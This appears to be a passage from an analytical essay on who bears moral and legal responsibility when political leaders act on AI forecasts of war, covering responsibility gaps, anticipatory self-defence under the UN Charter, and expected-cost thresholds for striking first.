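Both philosophers saw that advice could cause a similar problem. Matthias gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. A human expert could check every diagnosis, but if one were available, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if a mistaken display leads him to attack the wrong aircraft.

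The pilot has only seconds to decide, though, while the leader has days to order a second assessment or ask what the system has missed. A better comparison is Sparrow's example of long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target because the officer accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks this reasoning fails for autonomous weapons because they choose their own targets, but a forecast leaves that choice to the leader. A leader who strikes on a 70% forecast is in the same position as the artillery officer, and also has an estimate of the risk.

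Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, reach a similar conclusion about doctors. A doctor cannot be sure that a cancer will respond to a drug, but we can still judge whether prescribing it was reasonable given what the doctor knew. We can judge a decision to rely on AI in the same way. They think a responsibility gap would appear only if the AI had enough agency to be partly responsible itself, which they did not expect of any system foreseeable at the time. If they are right, the fourth premise undermines the argument, because a machine that is not a moral agent is a fallible tool like any other.

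Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, also denies that current machines are moral agents. To qualify, a machine would have to reflect on the plans and preferences its makers gave it and change them for reasons of its own, an ability Erskine calls reflexive autonomy. AI has advanced considerably since 2024, and someone may eventually build a system that qualifies. Leaders who acted on its forecasts would still be responsible for their decisions, just as they are when they follow the advice of human advisers, who are also moral agents.

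### What the leader needs to know

Most philosophers accept something like the first premise, but it leaves open how much knowledge is enough. The second premise assumes that leaders must understand how the system arrived at 70%. We don't usually require people to understand how something works before they rely on it. Sparrow and Hatherley repeat the philosopher Alex John London's example of doctors who prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They knew that it relieved pain, and roughly what could go wrong. A leader similarly needs to know how often the system has been right, in what kinds of crisis, and what will happen if it is wrong this time.

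A leader who lacks even this information at least knows that it is missing. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and hits a lorry cannot use not knowing it was there as an excuse, because the driver knew that the road ahead was out of sight.

Sometimes a leader has a false belief, such as that the developers tested the system on the rival in question. The philosopher Holly Smith analysed this kind of ignorance in 1983. In one of her examples, a doctor who has not read a recent medical journal, and so doesn't know the danger, gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. Smith called the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", a wrong that leaves someone ignorant later. The doctor was trying to help the baby, so any blame for the injury has to trace back to that failure.

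A leader's benighting act, the choice that caused their later ignorance, may have come years before the crisis. Perhaps the leader bought the system without asking for test results, or closed the office whose analysts knew the rival's army best. By the time the brigades move, it may be impossible to assess the forecast, as the second premise says, but only because of those earlier choices.

Philosophers disagree about how much a leader who carelessly bought a forecasting system is to blame if acting on its mistaken forecast starts a war. Blaming the leader only for the careless purchase seems too lenient, even though many officials make the same mistake without starting a war. Anyone who buys software to predict wars can foresee what its errors might lead to, so buying it carelessly already risks other people's lives. A leader who inherited the system last month has a better excuse for knowing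 little about it, but still has to decide how much to rely on it.

### Trusting an expert nobody can question

Leaders have long relied on experts whose reasoning they could not fully check. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

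AI forecasts do poorly on most of these criteria. Many systems give no argument for their forecasts, and a language model can write a persuasive argument that has little to do with how it produced the forecast. Agreement between systems is weak evidence if they learned from the same data. Secrecy limits how many outsiders can assess a system. Software has an advantage over the KGB officers who sent Moscow the warnings it wanted, since it has no career to protect, but its vendor has a financial interest in selling it.

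Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicts it. Forecasts of war are much harder to check, because wars are rare and acting on a warning can make it impossible to tell whether the warning was right. Leaders therefore have weaker grounds for trusting these forecasts than doctors have for trusting a well-tested cancer detector. This makes relying on a forecast riskier, but the leader still chooses to take that risk.

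The philosopher Richard Moran argues that when people tell us something, they take responsibility for its being true. Zeira assured ministers that war was unlikely, which is partly why the Agranat Commission could blame him and spare Dayan. Software can't take responsibility for a forecast in this way. Unless an official vouches for the forecast, and so becomes responsible for doing that carefully, the leader has nobody to share responsibility with. Relying on a machine may therefore leave a leader with more responsibility than relying on a person would.

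Opacity leaves the leader responsible for the decision but unable to explain it fully. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that respect for people requires us to give them reasons for how we treat them, and that a black box arguably can't supply any. Reservists whom the government sends to the border have at least as strong a claim to reasons as patients do. The leader can tell them why a 70% chance of attack was enough to mobilise, but not why the chance was 70%.

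### Many hands

No analyst, integrator or developer controls the decision (the third premise), but each controls their own work and can be responsible for it. It is hard to work out how much each person's contribution matters. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980: so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

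In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) hold a person responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have taken an action that was guaranteed to prevent it, whatever everyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody meets this condition, and diffusion of responsibility if several people do, in which case each may blame the others.

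One test of responsibility is whether someone could have prevented the outcome alone. If a first strike needs approval from both the president and parliament, and both approve one that turns out to be wrong, both are responsible because either could have stopped it. If mobilisation also needs both approvals, and both refuse before the rival attacks, neither is responsible by this test because neither could have guaranteed mobilisation alone. Requiring both approvals makes it harder to start a war by mistake, but it can also make it harder to say who is responsible for failing to prepare for one. Jiang and Naumov find the same responsibility gap, with no AI involved, in American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree.

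The test is too strict for everyday use. An analyst who reports a flaw in the system might halve the chance of a wrongful strike without ruling it out, and most people would blame an analyst who knew of the flaw and kept quiet. Jiang and Naumov base their test on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They attribute this principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but he stated it in order to attack it. For example, a leader who willingly orders a strike, unaware that a general would have launched it anyway, could not have prevented the strike but still seems responsible for ordering it.

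Staff can also shape the choices that leaders think they have. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) points out that a decision-maker's responsibility depends partly on choices that analysts have already made. For example, an analyst who sets the system's alarm threshold determines which crises the leader hears about. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow's argument about weapons by placing responsibility within the military chain of command. That works less well for a forecast, because a vendor's engineers, who are outside any chain of command, may have helped produce it.

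Integrators may know the most about a system's weaknesses but have little power. According to Müller and colleagues, the ministers and generals who use these systems can overrule them, or dismiss those who are outside consultants. Integrators may therefore keep their worries to themselves. Müller and colleagues also note that when a system fails, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and so overlook the integrators. An integrator who gave a written warning and was overruled has done most of what anyone could ask, but one who stayed silent to keep a contract shares the blame. A minister who made it clear that warnings were unwelcome shares it too.

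Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone makes a small mistake. Suppose a leader will strike if the forecast chance of an attack is above 65%, and a forecast without errors would have been 40%. A developer's old data adds 8 points, an analyst's loose definition of "attack" adds 12, and an error in combining two sources adds 10. The forecast rises to 70%, and the leader strikes. If any one of the three errors had been avoided, the forecast would have been 62% or less, so each was necessary for the war. But each was also an ordinary office mistake, and it seems unfair to blame any of these people for thousands of deaths.

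### The state as a responsible agent

The argument for a responsibility gap leaves out the state. Erskine argues that an organisation can be a moral agent if it has a lasting identity of its own, sees itself as a unit, and can carry out its decisions. Its procedures must also let it reflect on its reasons and reach decisions that some or all of its members would not have made individually. Most states meet these conditions, and only an organised group can wage a war.

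This helps with the three small errors. The state chose to let one number influence a decision about war, and it could have set up checks to catch errors that add up. Its failure to do so may be serious even though none of its employees behaved very badly.

Some philosophers deny that organisations can deserve blame beyond what their members deserve. States are also hard to punish fairly. Erskine acknowledges that states cannot suffer but their citizens can, so sanctions may hurt people who had no say in the war. A responsible state can still owe an apology, reparations and reforms. But if a *person* must be responsible, the three small errors may still leave a gap in responsibility.

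A leader might also try to shift blame to the state, or spread it among the many people involved. Erskine quotes the political scientist Michael Barnett's complaint that guilty parties name so many others that their own blame shrinks to "a meaningless fraction". In Erskine's view, when people deliberately act together towards a common goal, adding more people does not make each one less responsible. This applies well to cabinet ministers who vote for a strike, but less well to a developer who used old data without knowing what any minister would do with it.

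### Misplaced responsibility

Even if there is no gap, people may act as if there were. Erskine calls this danger "misplaced responsibility". Leaders may try to hand their responsibility to the machine, as Erskine and Miller fear, or believe that they share it and therefore have less of it. A machine that is not a moral agent cannot take on responsibility, but these mistakes could still do harm if they make leaders feel less answerable and take less care. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, similarly worries that over-reliance on AI and a habit of treating it as human could weaken people's moral agency in a crisis.

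Erskine thinks AI should raise our expectations of leaders and states. A government that can analyse a threat more thoroughly has less excuse for misjudging it. That is fair if the system improves the government's judgement, but a misleading system makes it harder to judge well.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology itself. The worry is that AI could become a "moral car wash", putting so many calculations, confidence scores and approvals between a leader and the violence that the violence feels like a technical matter. Filler compares leaders to a naval captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another. The navy still removes the captain, because command includes responsibility for how the crew behaves.

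A government can always decide in advance who will be accountable for a decision, so Filler is right that a gap in accountability is a choice. But a rule requiring a blameless captain to resign cannot make the captain deserve blame.

Even so, there is little room for a gap in moral responsibility. If the forecast failed because somebody was careless or dishonest, that person is at least partly responsible. If everyone took proper care and the forecast was wrong through bad luck, the harm may be nobody's fault. Sparrow and Hatherley compare this to a patient's allergic reaction that no doctor could have anticipated, which is a misfortune rather than a gap in responsibility. The main exception is a serious harm that results from several faults, each too small to deserve much blame.

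### When the machine knows better

Defenders of a responsibility gap have a better argument, which begins with a machine that outperforms people in ways nobody can explain. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would have chosen one time in 10,000. The move baffled commentators but helped AlphaGo win the game. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, expects military AI to show the same "unpredictable brilliance".

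A commander who receives such advice can't judge it on its merits, because by normal military standards it looks like a mistake. The commander can rely only on the system's general record, which other people were responsible for establishing. Simpson concludes that responsibility shifts to those who authorise and regulate the system, and that commanders who use it as instructed deserve neither blame for bad outcomes nor praise for good ones. If the expected benefits justified the risks, there may be nobody to blame for a disaster.

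A leader who rejects an AI's advice may also be to blame for what follows. Sparrow and Hatherley think doctors will be obliged to defer to machines that get better results for patients. Filler argues that a commander who avoids AI that could have reduced civilian deaths is accepting avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe. Suppose a system and a government's analysts have disagreed about 100 crises, and the system was right in 80 of them. A leader who always sided with the analysts would have been wrong 80 times. Siding with them again, with no reason to think that this crisis is different, would be reckless.

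No government has a record like that for wars. Even if a system had been right in four out of five disagreements, the evidence would be weak, because a result at least that good would occur 19% of the time if each side were equally likely to be right. Simpson recognises the related problem that success in training may not carry over to a real enemy who adapts. Winning is also harder to define in war than in Go, because a leader has to weigh lives, territory and the risk of a wider war.

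Simpson's argument also works better for commanders than for heads of government. A commander can say that headquarters approved the system, but a head of government is in charge of the people who approved it. The leader's most important decision may have been to adopt the system two years earlier, not to give the order on the night of the crisis. A leader can be at fault for following the forecast or for rejecting it, depending on the reasons, so the possibility of blame for refusing good advice does not create a responsibility gap either.

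### The moral crumple zone

Trying to make sure that somebody is responsible can lead to blaming someone unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

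In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

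Simpson imagines a more extreme case where a sailor holds down a button while a defence system fires at 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. The sailor is in the loop but has no time to decide anything. A navy might find it convenient to have a sailor to punish instead of accepting the blame itself, and Simpson calls this exploitative.

The equivalent in strategic forecasting might be an official who has to sign forty machine-written assessments in an eight-hour day, with twelve minutes for each. If one leads to a war, an inquiry will find the official's signature on it. The signature proves very little, because officials can vouch for a forecast only if they have the time to examine it, the information to judge it and the authority to reject it. Software can also narrow people's options until there is nothing left to decide. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested this effect by leaving some participants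 with only one option.

Filler fears that people like these will be blamed while senior leaders claim they knew too little. A head of government who has six minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack might be in a moral crumple zone, but one with two weeks to decide is not.

### Luck and four hard cases

How much we blame people can depend on results they couldn't control. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a driver who has neglected to check the brakes runs over a child. Another driver is just as careless but meets no child, and we blame that driver much less. Nagel and Bernard Williams called this moral luck. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that the two drivers are equally blameworthy, although the unlucky one is to blame for more things. His view is a sensible way to judge leaders, because it focuses on what they knew and did.

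Suppose a reliable AI system forecasts a 70% chance that a rival will attack, and the leader asks sensible questions before mobilising. Twelve reservists die in a train crash on the way to the border, and the rival turns out to have been only holding an exercise. The leader is responsible for the decision to mobilise but does not deserve blame for it. If ten leaders acted on ten well-calibrated forecasts of 70%, about three would be preparing for an attack that was never coming, and it would be unfair to blame only those three. The leader should still feel what Williams called agent-regret, the special regret of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own. A leader who struck first would have much more to answer for, because they would have knowingly accepted a 30% chance of killing people in a country that was not going to attack.

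**A reliable forecast warns of an attack, the leader does not mobilise, and the attack comes.** One leader reads the forecast, concludes that mobilising would provoke the rival, and sends an envoy instead. Another dislikes computers and leaves the briefing unread. The first may have made a reasonable decision that ended badly. The second was negligent, and would have been just as negligent if the rival had not attacked. There was a 30% chance of that, and luck would then have hidden the negligence. The second leader might even have been praised for staying calm. After the attack, the public may condemn both leaders for ignoring the warning, although the first took it into account.

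A forecast can come true only because a leader acts on it. Suppose an AI forecasts an invasion, the leader mobilises in response, and the frightened rival invades. The rival's government is responsible for choosing to invade, but the leader may also be responsible. If staff had warned that mobilising would make war almost certain, the leader knowingly provoked one. If nobody asked how the rival would react, the leader is to blame for not knowing, because the danger of frightening a rival has long been recognised in international politics. If the leader did ask, and the best available answer was that mobilising would deter an attack, the leader is not to blame. Developers share the blame if they knew that rewarding accuracy could favour self-fulfilling forecasts and did not tell anyone.

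Luck usually exposes a mistake by making its results visible, but here it makes the leader's mistaken decision to mobilise look like foresight, and the praise may never be corrected.

**Staff remove the doubts from a forecast before the leader sees it.** The full assessment includes a range of 35% to 85% and a note that nobody has tested the system since the rival reorganised its army. An aide cuts both to fit the briefing onto one slide, which shows only 70%, and the leader orders a strike. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a real gap in responsibility, because the staff knew about the doubts but the leader controlled the decision. However, the aide is to blame for keeping the doubts from the leader, and more so if the aide meant to encourage a strike. The leader has a partial excuse, which is weaker if he or she never asked about uncertainty, and weaker still if previous aides had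 lost their jobs for raising doubts.

This leader was unlucky in circumstances as well as in results. Another leader, just as incurious, might have had an aide who kept the range on the slide. We can't blame the second leader for a strike that never happened, but we can criticise both for depending on their aides' honesty. Luck can also protect the aide, because if the rival really was about to attack, nobody may ever look for what the aide left out.

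Now suppose the aide had asked a language model to shorten the assessment, and the model dropped the range. Nobody decided to mislead the leader. The aide should have compared the summary with the original, and whoever approved the software should have tested whether its summaries keep stated uncertainty. If both had done so with reasonable care and the range was still lost, the leader would have gone to war because of an accident. The state would owe the victims an explanation and compensation, but there might be no one they could fairly blame.

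## When can a forecast justify using force first?

Whether a leader deserves blame for striking first depends partly on whether the strike was permissible. Assessing a forecast carefully does not excuse the leader if the rules forbid acting on any forecast of that kind. Lawyers use the term "anticipatory self-defence" for force used against an attack that is expected but has not begun, and they were debating its limits long before AI.

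### The Charter and its exception

The United Nations Charter of 1945 bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. A state that uses force in any other case needs the Council's authorisation or the consent of the country where it uses force.

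The UN Security Council can act before an attack, because the UN Charter lets it respond to a "threat to the peace". A leader with a 70% forecast of an attack could take the evidence to the Council, although any of its five permanent members could veto action. According to the Evatt Foundation, an Australian research institute, a UN panel concluded in 2004 that the Charter needed no amendment because the Council could already deal with every kind of threat.

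Read literally, Article 51 rules out striking first on any forecast, because even an attack that is 99% likely has not yet happened. Some states accept anticipatory self-defence when an attack is imminent, while others, especially in the Global South, reject it even then, the lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, repeated during the 2026 war with Iran that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence, the Mail & Guardian reported. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), which defends the strikes that began that war, cites the Pentagon's law of war manual for the opposite view.

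### How soon is imminent?

The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In 1837 American sympathisers were using it to supply Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Militiamen from Canada crossed the border at night, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

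The leader in the two-week case fails this test because there is time to deliberate and there are three options to choose from. Early warning is one of the main attractions of AI forecasting, but the earlier the warning, the harder it is to claim that there was only time for a strike.

Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* points out that Webster's words describe the need for self-defence, not the attack. The difference matters if the chance to stop an attack will disappear before the attack comes. Suppose the rival will move its missiles into deep bunkers tomorrow and fire them in twelve days. The need to act might be immediate even though the attack is not. But this reading is open to the objection that a government can nearly always say its last chance is about to pass. The article adds that the International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify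 international law, does not consider the *Caroline* incident directly relevant to the modern law.

Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, called force a last resort in his 2017 speech *The modern law of self-defence*, but he took a fairly flexible view of imminence. His factors included the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, the likely damage, and whether a less harmful way of acting in self-defence was available, according to Gilbert (2017). Forecasts therefore have a place in the legal test, but Wright did not say how probable an attack must be.

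The campaign group Rights Watch objected, in *Most significant shift in a generation* (2017), that a threat must be specific and identifiable. Wright was mainly concerned with terrorist groups, but the objection also applies to strategic forecasts. A forecast of a 70% chance of an attack somewhere on the border within a fortnight is much less specific than an order for a named brigade to cross a named bridge on Thursday.

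### Pre-emption and prevention

A pre-emptive war aims to defeat an imminent attack, while a preventive war aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous when no attack is imminent. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, and the Security Council condemned it. After Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, Milanovic argued, according to Just Security, that states have no right to attack a weapons programme merely because an enemy might use the weapons later.

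The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had built a large nuclear arsenal. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* quotes him asking in 1950 why people who favoured bombing the Soviets tomorrow should not do it today. His argument works only if war is certain. The two countries never fought the nuclear war he wanted to pre-empt, and his attack would have killed millions of people.

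Forecasting software could make the two kinds of war harder to tell apart, because a probability alone doesn't show what period it covers. Suppose a hostile state always has a 1% chance of attacking in any given fortnight. The chance of at least one attack passes 70% in less than five years and reaches 93% in ten. A government could therefore produce an alarming figure for almost any enemy by choosing a long enough period, even if that enemy was very unlikely to attack this month.

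In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a standard that allows some first strikes before an attack is imminent. The rival must have shown a clear intention to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. Satellite images can help establish that the rival is preparing, and forecasts can estimate the danger of waiting, but the rival's intention is much harder for software to establish.

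### A threat of one's own making

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the threat to American forces was imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran and Iran would respond by attacking those forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) calls this double pre-emption because the forecast relies on two uncertain predictions. If Israel had an 80% chance of attacking, for example, and Iran then had an 80% chance of hitting American bases, the chance of both would be only 64%.

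The article's more serious objection is that the United States had spent months planning the attack with Israel. A state can't claim it had to use force against a danger it was helping to create, because it could have stopped helping. Rubio later retreated from the argument.

A leader whose own mobilisation has frightened a rival is in a similar but less blameworthy position. If the forecast chance of an attack rises from 70% to 90% after the mobilisation, the leader should try to reverse the increase by pulling some units back or inviting observers before claiming that a strike is the only option left. But the leader has not joined in anyone's aggression and keeps the right to resist if the rival invades.

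Most international lawyers think the strikes on Iran exceeded the right of self-defence, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). Many governments were more forgiving. Canada and Australia supported the strikes, and Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. The article discusses a possible reason, the argument that the law can't require a state to wait for an attack by an enemy committed to its destruction when the Security Council is paralysed. This argument has some merit, but it would let each government decide for itself when its existence was in danger, and an alarming forecast would make such a danger easy to claim.

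### What a just war requires leaders to predict

Legality is only part of the question. The just war tradition, a body of moral thought several centuries old, sets conditions of its own, and a leader who wants to strike first has to make predictions to meet each of these four:

| Condition | What it requires | What the leader must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A serious enough wrong, usually an attack | Whether the rival will attack |
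| Last resort | No less harmful way to achieve the aim | What talks, mobilisation or waiting would achieve |
| Proportionality | Harm that does not outweigh the good | The damage with a war and without one |
| Chance of success | A reasonable prospect of achieving the aim | How the war would go |

The 70% forecast helps only with the first condition. Once a rival has invaded, leaders no longer need a prediction to meet that condition, which is one reason defending against an actual attack is much easier to justify than using force first.

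*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines the chance of success, which software seems well suited to judge. People have a terrible record of judging it. Leaders overestimate their chances and underestimate the losses, and some have gone to war out of fear or revenge. In 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. Software might do better because it has no grievances.

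Renic still thinks the hope is misplaced, partly because success means something different in every war. Ukraine could define success as recovering Crimea or simply as surviving. In Libya in 2011, a good system would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory, but the country then collapsed. A leader could also have asked the system what Libya would look like five years later, so the question was as much at fault as the software. But Renic fears that leaders will stop asking such questions and concentrate on what they can measure, as American officials did when they counted enemy dead in Vietnam.

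A leader considering a limited strike must also predict whether it will escalate. Bombing one fuel depot, for example, would start the war it was meant to prevent if the rival responded with a full invasion.

### Predicted permissibility

A single forecast can easily replace all these judgements. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs, Erskine calls this the "risk of predicted permissibility". Decision-support systems may introduce "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into judgements about whether a war is allowed. Certainty here means that a statistical guess looks like an established fact, and singularity means that one answer displaces other possible interpretations. War then looks more permissible than the evidence warrants, and if this happens often enough, international norms of restraint weaken.

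In the two-week case, this could happen within one meeting, without anyone lying or misreading the forecast. An official reports a 70% chance of invasion, and half an hour later people are talking about "the invasion". When they discuss proportionality, they compare the harm of a strike with the harm of an invasion, ignoring the 30% chance that there will be no invasion.

Governments could also use forecasts to win over allies or a parliament, since a figure from a computer seems more impartial than a politician's opinion. A government with several systems could cite the most alarming forecast. If it has five independent systems, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quiet fortnight, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 23%.

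On the other hand, a 70% forecast makes the uncertainty clearer than a general's claim that the enemy is coming. Better forecasts might also show that force is unnecessary. A frightened leader who learns that the chance of attack is only 10% has a much weaker case for striking, and one who learns that talks would cut the risk from 70% to 25% can't honestly call a strike the last resort. Holmes and Wheeler's hope that AI could help leaders recognise a rival's fear supports this view.

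Erskine accepts that these systems have benefits, and the two views are compatible. The same software could encourage or discourage a war, depending on what the leader asks and whether the leader will accept a low estimate. A reliable forecast that an attack is unlikely removes the case for anticipatory self-defence. If the forecast is high, the leader must still show that force is a last resort, is proportionate and has a chance of success. Good forecasts should therefore rule out more first strikes than they support. Erskine's fear will come true if leaders treat a high forecast as enough to justify a strike and dismiss a low one as an error.

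### A threshold for striking

An illustrative calculation shows why the alternatives matter so much. Suppose that a country would suffer 100 units of harm if it were attacked and 60 if it struck first, whether or not the rival was going to attack. Defensive preparation, such as dispersing aircraft and fortifying the border, would reduce the harm from an attack to 70.

| Choice | Cost if the rival would attack | Cost if it would not | Expected cost at 70% |
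|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Strike first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Prepare | 70 | 0 | 49 |

If the chance of attack is *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p*. Striking is cheaper than waiting when

100*p* > 60, or *p* > 60%

Preparing has an expected cost of 70*p*, so striking is cheaper than preparing only when

70*p* > 60, or *p* > about 86%

If the forecast probability of attack is 70%, a leader who considers only waiting and striking will strike, but one who also considers preparing will prepare. Preparing usually involves some loss, but even if that loss were 5 whether or not an attack came, the threshold for striking would be about 79%.

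Time is valuable too. Suppose that the attack cannot come for a week, that a strike would work just as well then, and that new intelligence will by then have moved the forecast to either 95% or 20%. For today's 70% to be right, 95% must be twice as likely as 20%. A leader who waits for the week, then strikes at 95% and holds back at 20%, has an expected cost of

(2/3 × 60) + (1/3 × 20) ≈ 47

Striking today costs 60. The requirement of imminence has a similar effect, because it makes leaders wait while they can still learn something.

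### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 60 for the harm from a strike may include only harm to the leader's own side. Adding 30 for the civilians a strike would kill in the rival country raises the total to 90, so striking would be better than waiting only if the chance of attack were above 90%. Preparing would then be better than striking whatever the forecast, because even a certain attack would cause a prepared country a harm of only 70.

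Many philosophers would object to treating those deaths as just another harm to be weighed. They think killing people is harder to justify than failing to stop someone else from killing. Civilians in the rival country have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and arguably neither have conscripts in barracks without orders to attack.

The forecast may also be wrong. The officials in Friedman's survey were so overconfident that when people like them say 90%, the true probability might be below even the lower threshold. The estimates of harm are forecasts too, so if the strike's harm turned out to be 80 instead of 60, the threshold for striking rather than waiting should have been 80%. Because leaders usually underestimate the harm a war will do, they are likely to set their thresholds too low.

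Finally, the calculation assumes that the leader's actions don't affect the chance of attack. If preparing raised that chance from 50% to 80%, the expected loss from preparing would be 56, compared with 50 for waiting. If preparing deterred the rival and cut the chance to 20%, the expected loss would be 14. The security dilemma makes either result possible. A rival that learned the leader would strike once the forecast reached 60% would also have a reason to attack before then.

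### Evidence from other cases

A forecast may depend heavily on how other states have behaved. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of attack because seven in ten of the states in its records that moved armour like this went on to invade. That pattern may not be evidence of what this particular rival intends.

Philosophers of law discuss a similar problem. Of a hundred prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard and one stands aside. Nobody can tell who stood aside. If prosecutors charge a prisoner at random, he is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him. They might accept a conviction based on an eyewitness who is right only 95% of the time.

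Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the eyewitness's evidence is causally connected to what the accused did, while the 99% figure is not. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested in 2012 that the difference is sensitivity. If the accused had been innocent, the eyewitness would probably not have identified him, but the figure would still have been 99%.

The parts of a forecast differ greatly on that test. A country's history of starting wars is the same whether or not it plans to attack next week. Armoured brigades at the border are somewhat better evidence, although they could also be there for an exercise. An intercepted order to invade is much better, because a government that didn't plan to invade would be unlikely to issue one. Llama 3.3's blanket predictions of escalation in little-covered countries were not at all sensitive to whether escalation was coming.

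Analysts could check how much a forecast depends on the rival's current behaviour by removing recent data and running the model again. If the probability fell only from 70% to 65%, the forecast would rest almost entirely on the rival's past and on the behaviour of other states.

Enoch and colleagues also argue that punishing people on statistical evidence gives them less reason to obey the law. The prisoner who stood aside would have gained nothing by doing so. Likewise, a state has little to gain from restraint if it expects to be attacked because of how similar states have behaved.

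One reply is that all evidence depends on patterns. Analysts trust an intercepted order, for example, because earlier intercepts proved genuine. Another is that self-defence differs from punishment. If all hundred prisoners ran at the guard, and the guard knew that one of them meant no harm, most people would say the guard may fight back against any of them. Acquitting a guilty prisoner is usually a tolerable mistake, but a leader who waits too long might lose the capital.

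But the guard has no time to find out who is harmless, while the leader has two weeks. A statistical pattern justifies moving civilians away from the border, calling up some reserves and looking for better evidence, since these steps kill nobody. It does not justify bombing the rival while there is still time to learn what the rival is doing. Even a perfectly accurate 70% forecast can't show an intention that the rival has not yet formed.

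### When the machine makes a mistake

A state may still strike first because its system was wrong. In a policy brief in Erskine's collection and a longer article, Ashley Deeks asks when such a strike would break international law. Article 51 could impose strict liability, so that a state that struck because it wrongly believed it was under attack would be responsible however careful it had been. Deeks tentatively prefers a standard under which a state is not responsible for a mistake that was honest and objectively reasonable, given what it knew at the time.

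The past behavior of states gives this some support. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other states, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree.

Deeks applies the standard to three scenarios involving armed underwater vehicles that can fire without a human decision.

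**A flawed system.** Two of State B's warships are passing lawfully through State A's waters when State A's vehicles mistake them for attackers and sink them. State A may escape responsibility if it trained and tested the vehicles properly, but it should have to prove that it did. Even then, it might owe compensation.

In one hypothetical case, State B secretly corrupts data that State A's vehicles rely on, and the vehicles then fire on a cruise ship and a naval centre belonging to State C. If the corruption came before State A's final tests, State A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing should have caught it. If it came later, State A has a better defence. State B may be responsible for the attack on State C if State B could have foreseen it.

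Suppose State A's vehicles use sonar to examine State B's. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, State A's fire warning shots, and State B's then sink State A's. Each side's vehicles did what their designers intended. Deeks thinks both states probably acted unreasonably, because so many countries now use such vehicles that both states should have expected theirs to meet.

These machines act on their own, but Deeks thinks the same standard would presumably apply if a state used force because of a decision-support system. Beyond ordinary testing, a reasonable state would demand very high confidence in the system, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and run it against a simulated adversary. Deeks suggests raising the standard to "abundance of caution" if other states think these steps go beyond what is reasonable. The conclusions are tentative because there is little practice to go on, and *The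 Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality* also notes that legal scholars have written little about AI in decisions to begin using force.

It is unclear whether the standard would protect a state whose leader struck on a 70% forecast. Unlike a ship's crew that mistakes an airliner for a fighter, this leader knowingly took a risk, and the law does not specify what odds would make that risk reasonable. Milanovic would limit the defence of honest mistake to on-the-spot reactions in emergencies like the one Webster described, which would exclude a government that had two weeks to check.

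## Do people defer to machine advice?

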